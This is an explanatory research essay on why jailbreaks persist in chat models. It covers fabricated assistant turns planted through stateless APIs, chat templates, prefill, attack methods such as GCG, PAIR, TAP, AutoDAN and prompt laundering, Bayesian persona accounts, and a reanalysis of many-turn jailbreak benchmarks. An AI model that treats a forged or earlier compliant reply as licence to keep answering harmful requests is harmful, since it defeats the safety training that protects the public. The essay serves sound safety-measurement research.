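# Fabricated assistant turns as a test of why jailbreaks persist

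## How a chat model reads its own earlier replies

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Its training also teaches it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. People have found many ways to get around that training, and a model that has complied once in a conversation often complies again, even with requests it would have refused if they had come first.

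To study why jailbreaks persist, researchers can write the first compliant reply themselves, put it into the conversation as if the model had produced it, and check whether the model then behaves as it does after a real lapse. This planted reply is called a fabricated assistant turn. The method works because a chat model's input is quite different from what its user sees.

### One sequence of tokens

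A chat appears on screen as a column of messages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, gives developers a three-message example in *Chat templates*. The user writes "Hello, how are you?", the model answers "I'm doing great. How can I help you today?", and the user replies "I'd like to show off how chat templating works!"

The model receives the conversation as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments. It produces a likely next token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats. A piece of formatting code called the chat template turns the messages into this sequence. For Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the template puts a marker before each message to show whether it belongs to the user or the assistant, and another marker after it to show where it ends. After the user's last message, the software adds an assistant marker with nothing after it,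 which prompts the model to write a reply. Hugging Face warns that without this final marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

System text, which holds standing instructions from whoever runs the service, has its own marker and usually comes at the top of the chat. One of Hugging Face's examples is an instruction to always talk like a pirate. The markers also vary between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr share a base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct's template marks the start and end of each user message and has no marker to open the assistant's turn, so the assistant's text is whatever follows the user's end marker.

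None of these markers records where the assistant text came from. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, point out that chat models do not remember a conversation in the ordinary sense, because the software sends the earlier history with every new message and the model in effect starts over. Providers often cache the computation for text the model has already processed, but the cached values are the ones the model would compute again from the same tokens, so the cache saves money without adding information.

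A chat model assigns the same probabilities to whatever comes next whether it wrote an earlier reply itself or somebody typed in a word-for-word copy, as long as the rest of the sequence is the same. Authorship can make a difference only through the text, for instance if the reply contains a turn of phrase that this model would have chosen and a human forger would not.

The assistant marker is meant to identify text as the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activity and found that models also infer the speaker from a text's style, and that style tends to outweigh the marker when the two conflict. A model may therefore treat text as the assistant's because of its marker, its style, or both.

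Some models write out private reasoning before they answer. OpenAI returns that reasoning to developers in encrypted form, and with some models the software can feed the reasoning from earlier turns back in along with the replies. The sequence the model reads can then differ between a genuine reply and one typed in by hand, because only the genuine reply can come with a record of how the model arrived at it.

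### Who supplies the history

Because the model keeps no record of the conversation, many programming interfaces require the customer's software to send the entire history with each request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its interface as stateless by default and tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves. OpenAI likewise treats each text generation request as independent and lets developers pass in alternating user and assistant messages. One ordinary use for this is showing the model a sample answer in the desired format.

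A person using the ChatGPT website can't edit the model's earlier replies, because the service holds the conversation on its own servers and accepts only the next user message. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* says that services that keep the history themselves, such as Copilot and ChatGPT, are not open to a forged reply sent by the client. That is right about forged replies sent directly as assistant turns, but Wei and colleagues got models to accept a fake history typed inside a single user message.

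Developers can now hand the storage over as well:

| Provider | Stored history | History sent by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Through a stored conversation, or by passing the identifier of the previous response | Still possible |
| Google | The default in its Interactions API, which keeps records for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier | Possible, by resending everything |
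| Anthropic | Through message threads, a beta feature, which expire five minutes after the last request | The default |

Where a conversation is stored determines who can write its history. Even when the server stores it, the server still has to feed the earlier turns back into the model. OpenAI's billing reflects this, since a developer who passes only the identifier of the last response still pays for all the earlier tokens in the chain as input.

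An experimenter can plant a past reply through a stateless interface, and has complete control over the sequence when the model runs on their own computer. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) proposes a change that could prevent this in commercial models: providers would sign each conversation cryptographically and reject any history that someone has altered. Anthropic's newer models already block a related technique called prefill, in which the developer supplies the opening of the reply the model is about to write, but developers can still supply whole earlier replies.

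### Refusals, jailbreaks and success rates

Classic refusal training teaches a model to decide from the request whether to comply in full or decline. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes this as the method behind the company's earlier production models and explains what replaced it in GPT-5. The newer training penalises replies that break the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards the remaining replies for being helpful. A model trained this way may answer part of a dangerous question in harmlessly general terms, as its makers intended, which makes it harder to tell when a lapse has occurred.

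A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training teaches it to refuse. Russinovich and Salem use the word more broadly, for any method of getting round a safety protocol, which would include tampering with the model's weights. Jailbreaks still work, but much better on some systems than on others. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers tests of frontier systems on weapons-related and hacking requests. Some systems resisted every family of jailbreak the testers tried, while others had many vulnerabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have made their models more robust, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

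Researchers usually measure jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge scores as answered. The judge may be a person, another language model or a script that searches for stock refusal phrases, and this choice can affect the rate more than any other factor. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models with the same 50 requests. One attack, which translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, scored 96.0% when the judge only checked that refusal phrases were absent, and 2.7% when a language model rated how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers then read the final replies selected from one of the models. In 31 of the 50, the model had only translated the request back into English.

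Whether a request counts as answered also depends on the number of attempts, because studies commonly require only one of K attempts to succeed. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect with Llama 2, which answered none of the 50 plain requests in the main benchmark. When they repeated each request 100 times, in the original wording and with no jailbreak, the language-model judge rated at least one answer successful for half of the requests.

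In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate the same underlying quantity, and the judge must measure it validly. They compare violating the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Both conditions apply to an experiment with planted replies because it compares success rates.

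### What persistence is

Persistence means that after a first compliant reply, a model breaks its rules on later requests more often than it would if the same requests were made in a new conversation. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests after a lapse. If it would have answered 35 of them in a new conversation, the lapse explains very little, but if it would have answered only two, the increase needs explaining.

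Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, built a benchmark around these later requests. They separate follow-ups that expand on the first harmful question from follow-ups on an unrelated harmful subject. The distinction matters because it is less surprising for a model to elaborate on an answer already in its context than to move on to a new kind of harm. Russinovich and Salem report a spread to related topics in their own tests, and Microsoft says it can also cross categories, but neither gives figures for it.

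Yang and colleagues also write out the model's full input at the second turn, which is the first request in its jailbroken form, followed by the model's first output and the new request. This input contains both the compliant reply and the jailbreak that produced it, so if the model now answers a second harmful request, the cause could be the jailbreak, the reply or the two in combination. Observing real lapses can't separate these explanations. That requires either changing the reply while leaving everything around it the same, or keeping a compliant reply and removing the jailbreak. In both cases, someone other than the model supplies an assistant turn.

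### Genuine, fabricated and transplanted turns

An assistant turn is a message in a conversation that is marked as the model's. It is genuine if the model generated it in the conversation being tested. For example, a user asks whether the moon or the sun is bigger, the model answers "The sun", and the software sends that answer back to the model unchanged with the user's next question.

A turn is fabricated if the model did not generate it in that conversation, no matter who wrote it. OpenAI's *Conversation state* includes a harmless example, a knock-knock joke that shows developers how to pass in a history. The developer supplies the assistant's line "Who's there?" as well as the user's lines before and after it, and the model generates only the reply to "Orange". "Who's there?" is therefore fabricated, even though the model would very likely have written the same line.

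A transplanted turn is a fabricated turn copied from another model or another conversation. For example, someone might copy "The sun" from a chat with one model and paste it into a chat with a different model as that model's own answer. A reply the same model gave in a separate chat last week also counts as transplanted if someone pastes it into today's chat. This last case is useful because the model did write the words, but in a different conversation.

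Fabricated assistant turns test whether a compliant reply that the model never wrote sustains rule-breaking as well as one that it did write. If it does, text in the assistant's place is enough for the rule-breaking to persist, which counts against any explanation that requires the model to have produced the lapse itself. If genuine lapses last longer, some difference between the two sequences must be responsible. That difference could be a trace of the model's own style in the wording, but it could equally be a leftover jailbreak, some saved reasoning, or a forged reply that was shorter or clumsier than the real one. An experimenter has to rule out those last three before concluding that the model recognises its own words.

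## What each explanation of persistence predicts

Comparing genuine and fabricated lapses is only useful if the explanations of persistence predict different results. On the imitation account, the model continues the pattern of the preceding text without inferring who wrote it. On the character-inference account, the model treats earlier replies as evidence of what kind of speaker the assistant is, and continues as that speaker. On the self-recognition account, the model processes its own text differently from other text, so it is more likely to continue a lapse that it wrote itself.

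### Where the accounts come from

Language models are good at continuing patterns. If a prompt contains a few questions with rhyming answers, the answer to the next question will probably rhyme too. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) calls this carrying on "in the same vein". If imitation explains why jailbreaks persist, then once a conversation contains a harmful request and a full answer, the model fully answers the next harmful request to continue the pattern.

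Shanahan and colleagues also describe a chatbot as playing a role, which it draws from the novels, screenplays and interviews in its training data. On this simulator view, the model keeps a range of characters open rather than settling on one in advance, and the conversation narrows the range. To illustrate this, they imagine a person asking the chatbot to think of an object and then asking yes-or-no questions. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object, because it never chose one and its answers only narrowed the set of possible objects.

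Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, which have had no training as assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to commercial chatbots. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many personas, and that later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. This still leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, and the conversation narrows it further. Marks and colleagues argue that many-shot jailbreaks work because they fill the context with examples of compliance, which are overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests.

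Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the persona explains. Some jailbreaks use strings of near-gibberish found by computer search, and Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string gives the model any information about the Assistant's character. They suggest that it exploits a bug that makes the reply open compliantly, and that the model then infers from the opening that the Assistant is complying. That is plausible, but the persona explanation becomes hard to test if any result that doesn't fit can be blamed on a bug, so an experimenter should decide in advance which results would count against it.

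Self-recognition is less developed as an explanation of persistence. Models can sometimes identify their own text, but this does not imply that they adhere to it more closely. Recognising oneself may also differ little from recognising a character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) interprets one model's judgements of authorship as a comparison of how well the Assistant and another persona would each predict the text. The evidence is correlational, but if the interpretation is right, self-recognition is a form of inference about the speaker.

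### Two speakers and Bayes' rule

Character inference has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the assistant could be only one of two speakers, a strict one or a permissive one, and that the odds at the start are 99 to 1 in favour of strict. Suppose also that a particular compliant reply is 50 times likelier from the permissive speaker. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds of permissive after the reply = odds before × P(reply | permissive) / P(reply | strict)

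The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. One compliant reply turns odds of 1 to 99 for the permissive speaker into 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. A second such reply multiplies the odds by 50 again, giving 2,500 to 99, or about 96%.

Now the assistant refuses a request. A strict speaker refuses with probability 0.98 and a permissive speaker with probability 0.30, so the refusal multiplies the odds that the speaker is permissive by 0.30/0.98, or about 0.31. The speaker is still about 88% likely to be permissive.

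An experimenter can't observe these probabilities directly, but they imply a compliance rate. If the permissive speaker answers 70% of harmful requests and the strict speaker 2%, the chance that the model answers the next one is the average of the two rates, weighted by the probability of each speaker.

| Replies so far | Probability of the permissive speaker | Chance that the model answers the next harmful request |
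|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.7% |
| One compliant | 34% | 25% |
| Two compliant | 96% | 67% |
| Two compliant, then a refusal | 88% | 62% |

All these numbers are invented. Given the refusal rates, the permissive speaker is only 35 times as likely to comply (0.70/0.02), so the rest of the factor of 50 has to come from how the reply is written, for instance its eager tone or lack of warnings. Two replies that give away the same harmful information can therefore provide different amounts of evidence about the speaker.

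How strongly a compliant reply suggests a permissive speaker also depends on the request. Suppose a jailbreak is so effective that the strict speaker answers 35% of the time and the permissive speaker 70%. Compliance is then only twice as likely from the permissive speaker, so one compliant reply raises the probability of that speaker from 1% to about 2%. A fabricated answer to a plainly worded harmful request would be much stronger evidence, because a strict speaker would hardly ever give one. Character inference can therefore predict that a fabricated lapse will sustain more rule-breaking than a real one, unless the jailbreak that produced the real one is still in the conversation and still working.

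Marks and colleagues describe a similar effect in training. Models that learn to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can start to express a desire to harm humans. This does not happen if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, because the model is then just following instructions.

### The Waluigi effect

In the worked example, the assistant slides into the permissive character faster than it returns. Cleo Nardo made a much stronger version of this claim in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), an online essay named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. It mainly claims that training a model to have a property makes the opposite property easier to bring out. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023) separates this from a further claim about persistence, which it calls the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture", that conversations tend to fall into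 the bad character and stay there.

Nardo's example is a chatbot prompted to hate croissants. It could be a sincere croissant-hater (the luigi) or a croissant-lover pretending to hate them (the waluigi). A single word of praise permanently rules out the sincere hater, who would never praise a croissant, but no amount of criticism rules out the pretender, who would often criticise them too. Nardo concludes that the longer a conversation runs, the more likely it is to have collapsed into the waluigi.

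The worked example has a milder form of the same asymmetry. A compliant reply multiplies the odds that the speaker is permissive by 50, while a refusal divides them by only about 3.3, because the permissive speaker also refuses fairly often. Undoing one compliant reply therefore takes four refusals. After two compliant replies, three refusals bring the probability of the permissive speaker below 50%, and seven bring it back to 1%.

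The asymmetry comes entirely from the likelihood ratios. If the permissive speaker refused only 1% of requests instead of 30%, the strict speaker would be 98 times as likely as the permissive one to refuse. One refusal after two compliant replies would then cut the probability of the permissive speaker from 96% to about 20%, making it easier to return to refusal than to shift into compliance.

In Nardo's argument, the collapse is permanent because the good character has no chance of saying the bad line. If the strict speaker had zero probability of complying, a single compliant turn would make the likelihood ratio infinite, and no number of refusals could make that speaker probable again. Even a small chance of complying makes the collapse reversible, and well-behaved models do sometimes comply, as Llama 2 did when Nguyen and colleagues kept repeating plain harmful requests.

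Readers raised a related objection in the comments. Suppose Luigi always says A, Waluigi says A or B with equal probability, and both start out equally likely. Every A doubles the odds of Luigi, so the chance of ever seeing a B levels off at 50%. Another reader replied that a model can only process a limited stretch of text. If its context holds only the last ten outputs, the probability of Waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B will appear eventually, and if Waluigi says only B from then on, the model never returns to Luigi. Nardo accepted the point about limited context but conceded that the transition is not inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating the same word.

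The essay's evidence is a list of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, turned hostile and did not become friendly again. This evidence is weak because people collected the conversations for the chatbot's bad behavior, so a brief lapse followed by a recovery was less likely to be included.

### Whether models update like this

The Bayesian view of learning from a prompt goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues' *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In their example, the prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 most often completes it with "Polish". They argue that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share, here the link from a name to a nationality. They prove that under certain conditions, each additional example makes the wrong concepts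 less likely relative to the right one, until only the right one affects the prediction.

The theory assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple generators that move between unseen states), that the model fits this text perfectly, and that the right concept appears in the text and is distinct enough from the others. A safety-trained chatbot meets none of these conditions exactly. The hidden concept in the theory is also a task rather than a speaker, so applying the theory to character inference requires a further step.

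Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the Bayesian view on real models, including on unsafe behaviour. They filled the context with examples and measured how the probability of the next matching response grew. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that taught it to follow instructions. In their fitted equation, that training lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the probability still rose to its maximum. In the two-speaker example, this corresponds to changing the starting odds of 99 to 1 without changing the factor of 50 by which each compliant reply favours the permissive speaker. If training had raised the starting odds against the permissive speaker to 9,999 to 1, three compliant replies would still have raised that speaker's probability to about 93%.

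However, other curves fit just as well. Across seven models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian equation and 0.160 for an ordinary logistic curve. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, came closer to testing inference about a character. They gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a series of chat exchanges in which the user asked whether a statement was something the assistant would say. The researchers supplied the answers, so these were fabricated turns, and the answers fitted a personality such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. For Llama 3.1 8B, their equation predicted the chance of another fitting answer very well, with a correlation of 0.98 on data they had held back. Leaving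 out a term for direct changes to the model's internal activity, the equation is:

log odds of the personality after N exchanges = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is a discount. The simple two-speaker calculation has no discount, so two replies count twice as much as one. In these models, evidence adds up more slowly. If α were 0.5, an illustrative value, two compliant replies would raise the probability of the permissive speaker to about 72% instead of 96%.

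This is good evidence that planted replies shift a model's behaviour in an orderly way, but it doesn't show that the model is inferring a character. Bigelow and colleagues got similar results when models had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news, a task that involves no personality. They also took the probability of the answer as a direct measure of the model's belief, so a model that had only picked up a rule for answering would give the same results as one that had inferred a character. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) instead measures belief from the model's internal activity. Each prompt lists first-person statements from one persona, and the measurement is taken at the end of a line that is identical in every prompt.

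Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, argue that models are not Bayesian. Their test uses the fact that a Bayesian can't learn anything, on average, from data it generated itself. Suppose the model in the worked example answers its first harmful request 2.7% of the time. If it considers only whether it complied or refused, it should answer about 20% of second requests after complying and 2.2% after refusing. Since it usually refuses, its average rate of answering second requests is still 2.7%.

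Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three artificial tasks. The rule held over short runs of generated data, but the models' predictions drifted over longer ones. The rule applies when the order of the data doesn't matter, which is not the case in most conversations, so the drift does not rule out character inference in chat. It does suggest a check for genuine turns, which requires keeping every first reply, including the refusals, rather than only the lapses. An experimenter can then see whether the average success rate on the second request is higher than when the same request opens a new conversation. If it is, and the first request alone does not explain the increase, the model's own output is changing its behavior more than Bayes' rule allows.

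### When every token is the same

Shanahan and colleagues describe a language model as a probability distribution over the next token given the tokens so far, P(w_{n+1} | w_1 … w_n). The formula doesn't include who wrote the tokens, so the model computes the same distribution after a genuine conversation as after an exact copy, provided the copy includes any hidden reasoning.

This holds on all three explanations. A model can recognise its own writing only from the text in front of it, so it would recognise a perfect copy just as readily. It could therefore treat a forged turn differently from a real one only if the forgery fails to reproduce some feature of the text, or if something is lost on replay.

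Replaying only the visible part of a conversation can leave out information the model relied on. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot playing an object-guessing game could write its object down in a monologue hidden from the user. It would then name the same object however often it generated the final reply. If someone copied only the visible questions and answers into a new conversation, the object would be missing and the model might name another. Similarly, a model might comply with a request because it reasoned privately that the user is a qualified researcher. Replaying the reply without that reasoning would remove the justification that the model might otherwise apply to the next request.

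Replaying a conversation from its text can lose smaller details too. The model may have written a word as two tokens that the software encodes as one when it reads the text back in. If an experimenter altered the model's internal activity while it wrote the lapse, replaying the text won't reproduce that alteration. A good way to test the setup is to replay a genuine conversation from its saved tokens. If later behaviour differs by more than chance and tiny rounding errors can explain, something besides the tokens has changed.

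### Four changes that separate the accounts

Experimenters can vary the topic of the next request, the actual author of the compliant reply, its style, and the person or model it is attributed to in the conversation.

| Change | Imitation | Character inference | Self-recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next request is on a new topic | Persistence fades as the request looks less like the earlier one | Persistence spreads as far as the inferred trait does | Genuine replies keep their advantage on both topics |
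| Another author writes a similar reply | Little change | Little change | Persistence falls |
| The reply has the same content in a new style | Persistence falls if the style breaks the pattern | Persistence changes if the style suggests a different kind of speaker | Persistence falls as the style moves away from the model's own |
| The same words carry someone else's name | Much of the effect remains | Most of the effect disappears | The effect disappears only if recognition depends on the name |

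Changing the topic may not show which explanation is right, because a model could pick up a pattern as general as "every request gets a full answer" and carry it from chemistry to fraud without any idea of a character. It could also infer a speaker who is relaxed about hacking and strict about everything else. A better test is to follow the lapse with a question that is harmless to answer, such as whether the assistant would point out a billing error in its user's favour. A permissive or malicious character might answer that differently, while a habit of answering in full would not affect the answer. Marks and colleagues report a similarly wide spread from training. A model that had learned to use archaic bird names also claimed that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century.

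To test whether authorship matters, an experimenter can replace the model's lapse with one from another model that gives the same information at the same length. This tests self-recognition only if the replacement still reads differently from the model's own writing. Changing both author and style is more informative. If self-recognition drives persistence, rewriting the model's own lapse in another model's style should weaken persistence, and rewriting the other model's lapse in the model's own style should strengthen it. On the character account, a neutral change such as British spelling should not affect persistence, but adding reluctance and warnings should, because a stricter speaker is more likely to write that way.

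Changing who the reply is attributed to gives the clearest contrast between imitation and character inference. The experimenter can leave the reply in place and add a note that another chatbot wrote it, or quote it in the user's message instead. Either way, the model can still imitate the words, but they are now evidence about somebody else's character. The note is the cleaner test because moving the reply also breaks the pattern of user and assistant turns.

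Models respond to such labels in at least one other setting. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten language models graded texts, and all ten gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another's. Actual authorship had no such effect on the average score once the analysis excluded two judges that were poor at telling texts apart. Grading a text is different from continuing a conversation, though, and Ye and colleagues found that style tends to outweigh the marker when a model infers who is speaking. If the jailbreak persists after the name changes, the model may be imitating, or it may not have accepted the new name.

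### Why a successful forgery doesn't refute character inference

If a fabricated reply sustains rule-breaking exactly as well as a genuine one, the result can't decide between imitation and character inference, because both predict that a convincing fabrication will work. A model that imitates can copy the reply whoever wrote it, and a model that infers the assistant's character from the reply needs only to take it as the assistant's.

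If a fabricated reply works, that is evidence against the self-recognition account, but the strength of the evidence depends on how closely the reply matches the model's own style. Self-recognition also predicts that a near-perfect copy will work, because the model has almost nothing to recognise as foreign. The evidence is strongest when the model can distinguish the reply's style from its own and the reply still works just as well.

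Too many planted replies can also hide a real difference between forged and genuine ones. Suppose a forged reply is only 20 times more likely from the permissive speaker, while a genuine one is 50 times more likely. After one reply, the permissive speaker is about 17% likely in the forged condition, and the model would answer about 13% of the next requests, compared with 34% and 25% in the genuine condition. After three replies, the permissive speaker is 98.8% likely in the forged condition and 99.9% in the genuine one, and the model would answer about 70% of requests in both.

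## Measuring how long a genuine jailbreak lasts

Before testing whether a fabricated lapse works as well as a genuine one, an experimenter has to measure the genuine one. The experimenter starts a new conversation, sends a harmful request with a jailbreak, and lets the model write its own reply. If a judge scores the reply as a real answer to the request, the experimenter keeps the whole conversation in context, sends a second harmful request without a jailbreak, and scores the new reply. If the second request included its own jailbreak, the model might be responding to that instead.

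It helps to draw the second request at random and to send one after failed attacks as well as successful ones. The follow-ups are then about equally hard in both groups, so any difference between the groups has to come from something earlier in the conversation.

### Second-turn success, excess and decline

Second-turn success is the simplest measure:

second-turn success = conversations where the model answers both requests / conversations where it answers the first

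Persistence is the rate at which the model answers second requests after a jailbreak, minus the rate for the same requests in new conversations. Both rates need the same judge, sampling settings and number of attempts. If a model already answers most harmful requests, the rate cannot rise much after a jailbreak, so the best follow-ups are ones it usually refuses.

To measure decline, the experimenter makes a third request, a fourth and so on, and tracks how the excess changes. The experimenter has to continue after a refusal and keep every conversation with a first lapse in the denominator. Suppose 100 conversations contain a lapse. The model answers the next request in 40 of them, and the one after that in 30 of those 40 and none of the other 60. The success rate has fallen from 40% to 30%, but someone who kept only the 40 conversations where the model answered the earlier request would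 report 75% for the later one.

Follow-ups on the same subject are harder to handle. One of Yang and colleagues' follow-ups asks what additional resources the second step requires. A new conversation has no second step to ask about, so there is no baseline from which to calculate an excess. A same-subject follow-up needs to make sense by itself, for example as a full request about a neighbouring topic.

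### What Many-Turn Jailbreaking measured

For their benchmark, MTJ-Bench, Yang and colleagues attacked 15 models with 320 requests from HarmBench, an existing collection of harmful test requests. Fourteen of the models have open weights, and the other is Claude 3 Sonnet. The first draft dates from June 2024, so all the models are old.

The researchers used four attacks. GCG automatically searches for a string of characters to add to the request. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly, and TAP does the same while exploring several lines of rewriting at once. AutoDAN starts from hand-written jailbreaks and evolves them with a genetic algorithm. The researchers tested Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 2 70B only with prompts they had optimised on smaller models.

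Yang and colleagues followed each first request with ten unrelated ones, whether or not the first attack had worked, which makes 3,200 unrelated follow-ups per model and attack. They asked related follow-ups, eleven for each first request, only when the first attack had succeeded. The published averages for related and unrelated follow-ups therefore describe different sets of conversations, and the unrelated average does not measure second-turn success as defined above.

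The missing rate can be calculated from other figures in the paper. GCG succeeded on 83 of the 320 first requests to Llama 2 7B, so 830 unrelated follow-ups came after a success and 2,370 after a failure. The model answered 3.75% of all 3,200 follow-ups, or 120. Yang and colleagues also report that 1.56% of follow-ups succeeded after the first request had failed, or 37 of the 2,370. That leaves 83 answers to the 830 follow-ups after a success, a rate of 10%.

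The 1.56% must be a share of the follow-ups that came after a failure, though Yang and colleagues don't say what it is a percentage of. With AutoDAN on Claude 3 Sonnet, the corresponding figure is 2.57%, slightly more than the 2.56% of all follow-ups that succeeded, so it can't be a share of all follow-ups.

The same calculation for every model gives these averages:

| Attack | Unrelated, all conversations (published) | Unrelated, after a success (calculated) | Unrelated, after a failure (published) | Related, after a success (published) |
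|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 21% | 37% | 9% | 55% |
| PAIR | 20% | 36% | 11% | 56% |
| TAP | 21% | 35% | 10% | 53% |
| AutoDAN | 29% | 48% | 10% | 65% |

Models answered unrelated follow-ups three to five times as often after a successful attack as after a failed one. With GCG, the table shows that the answer rate was 18 percentage points higher for related follow-ups than for unrelated ones when both rates cover only conversations where the first attack succeeded. The gap appears to be 34 points if that restriction isn't applied to both rates.

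Even the smaller gap is uncertain, because the two kinds of follow-up had different judges. A HarmBench classifier scored the answers to unrelated follow-ups, while Claude 3 Sonnet scored the answers to related ones from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. Sonnet's verdicts agreed fairly well with human labels on 100 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it was instructed to count any answer to a copyright question as a violation, even though one of the copyright follow-ups is about how to prevent infringement.

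Some of the calculated rates are based on very few lapses. For example, only 18 GCG attacks succeeded on Claude 3 Sonnet. Its calculated success rate is 74% for unrelated follow-ups, while the published rate for related ones is 15%. It would be strange if the model really complied with unrelated follow-ups that much more often. Ten follow-ups to the same lapse also share one prompt and one reply, so they provide much less evidence than ten separate lapses would.

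### The missing baseline

Yang and colleagues don't report how often the models answer the same requests asked plainly in new conversations. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the requests, reports this rate for 13 of the 15 models. On average, those models answered 24% of the 320 test requests without a jailbreak.

For the same 13 models, the rate on all unrelated follow-ups was 22 to 23% after GCG, PAIR and TAP, and 32% after AutoDAN. The headline figures for three of the four attacks are therefore no higher than the baseline. The comparison is rough because two teams ran the tests separately, possibly with different settings, but it shows that a second-turn rate can be misleading without a baseline.

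After a successful first attack, these 13 models answered unrelated follow-ups more often, on average, than plain requests. The calculated rate after a success is 34 to 35% for GCG, PAIR and TAP, about 10 points above the plain rate, and 54% for AutoDAN, about 30 points above it. The excess varies a lot between models. Llama 2 7B answered 10% of unrelated follow-ups after a successful GCG attack and 0.6% of plain requests. For Vicuna 7B the rates were 23% and 24%, so there is no sign that the lapse made any difference. Llama 2 70B alone accounts for over a third of the average GCG excess, and its figure is based on only 20 lapses.

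After a failed attack, the 13 models answered only 9 to 11% of follow-ups, compared with the plain rate of 24%, so refusals may persist too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, observed that explicit refusals can make a model more defensive in later turns. If refusals do persist, comparing successful attacks with failed ones exaggerates the effect of a lapse, because part of the gap (more than half with GCG) comes from the refusals.

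Yang and colleagues also report a "gain", the share of requests that failed when attacked directly but got an answer as a follow-up in at least one conversation. It averages 9 to 12%. The gain is useful to an attacker, who gets those answers without searching for another jailbreak. It is a flawed measure of persistence because it compares the follow-up with an attacked request instead of a plain one, and because it grows with the number of tries. The gain nearly doubled on the two models where Yang and colleagues raised the number of follow-ups from 10 to 200.

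### Up to five turns

For Llama 2 7B and 13B, Yang and colleagues continued the conversations after GCG attacks to five turns:

| Model | Second turn | Third turn | Fourth turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.75% | 78.32% | 80.23% | 67.09% |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.19% | 80.29% | 79.32% | 78.33% |

The caption calls the follow-ups unrelated but names the set of related ones. The second-turn rates match the published results for unrelated follow-ups. Yang and colleagues comment that a model that has answered a second request is very likely to keep answering, so the later rates presumably cover only conversations in which the model answered the second request. That would be about 120 of the 3,200 conversations for the smaller model and 102 for the larger.

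Selection could produce the jump from under 4% to about 80% even if a second lapse doesn't make the model more likely to comply. Suppose the jailbreak strongly affects the model in 5% of conversations, where the model answers 80% of all requests, and has no effect on later requests in the other 95%, where the model refuses them all. Second-turn success is then 4%. Among conversations where the second request succeeds, success is 80% at the third turn and every later one, even though the model's earlier replies have no influence on its later ones.

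To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to follow every conversation after a first lapse, including those where the model refused the second request. If the model answers the third request as often after refusing the second as after answering it, the refusal made no difference and something else in the conversation is keeping the jailbreak going.

### Follow-ups that build on the first answer

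*Harmful Prompt Laundering* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2025) tested a more purposeful kind of follow-up. Its attack hides sensitive words in code and asks the model to work out how a harmful event came about. The researchers then had GPT-4 supply new details about the situation, such as the structure of the target's computer system, and asked the attacked model to improve its plan.

When the first attack worked, the second request succeeded more than 75% of the time on every model Joo and colleagues evaluated. An answer counted as a success only if it received the top score on a five-point scale. They also had GPT-4 compare the two answers, and it rated the second more harmful in over 75% of cases.

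This result conditions on a first success, so it properly counts as second-turn success. It shows that an attacker who has obtained a plan can usually get a better one. It can't be used to calculate an excess, because a request to revise a plan can't open a conversation. It also can't show whether the model had become more willing to cause harm in general, because the follow-up concerned the same plan, which was already in the context.

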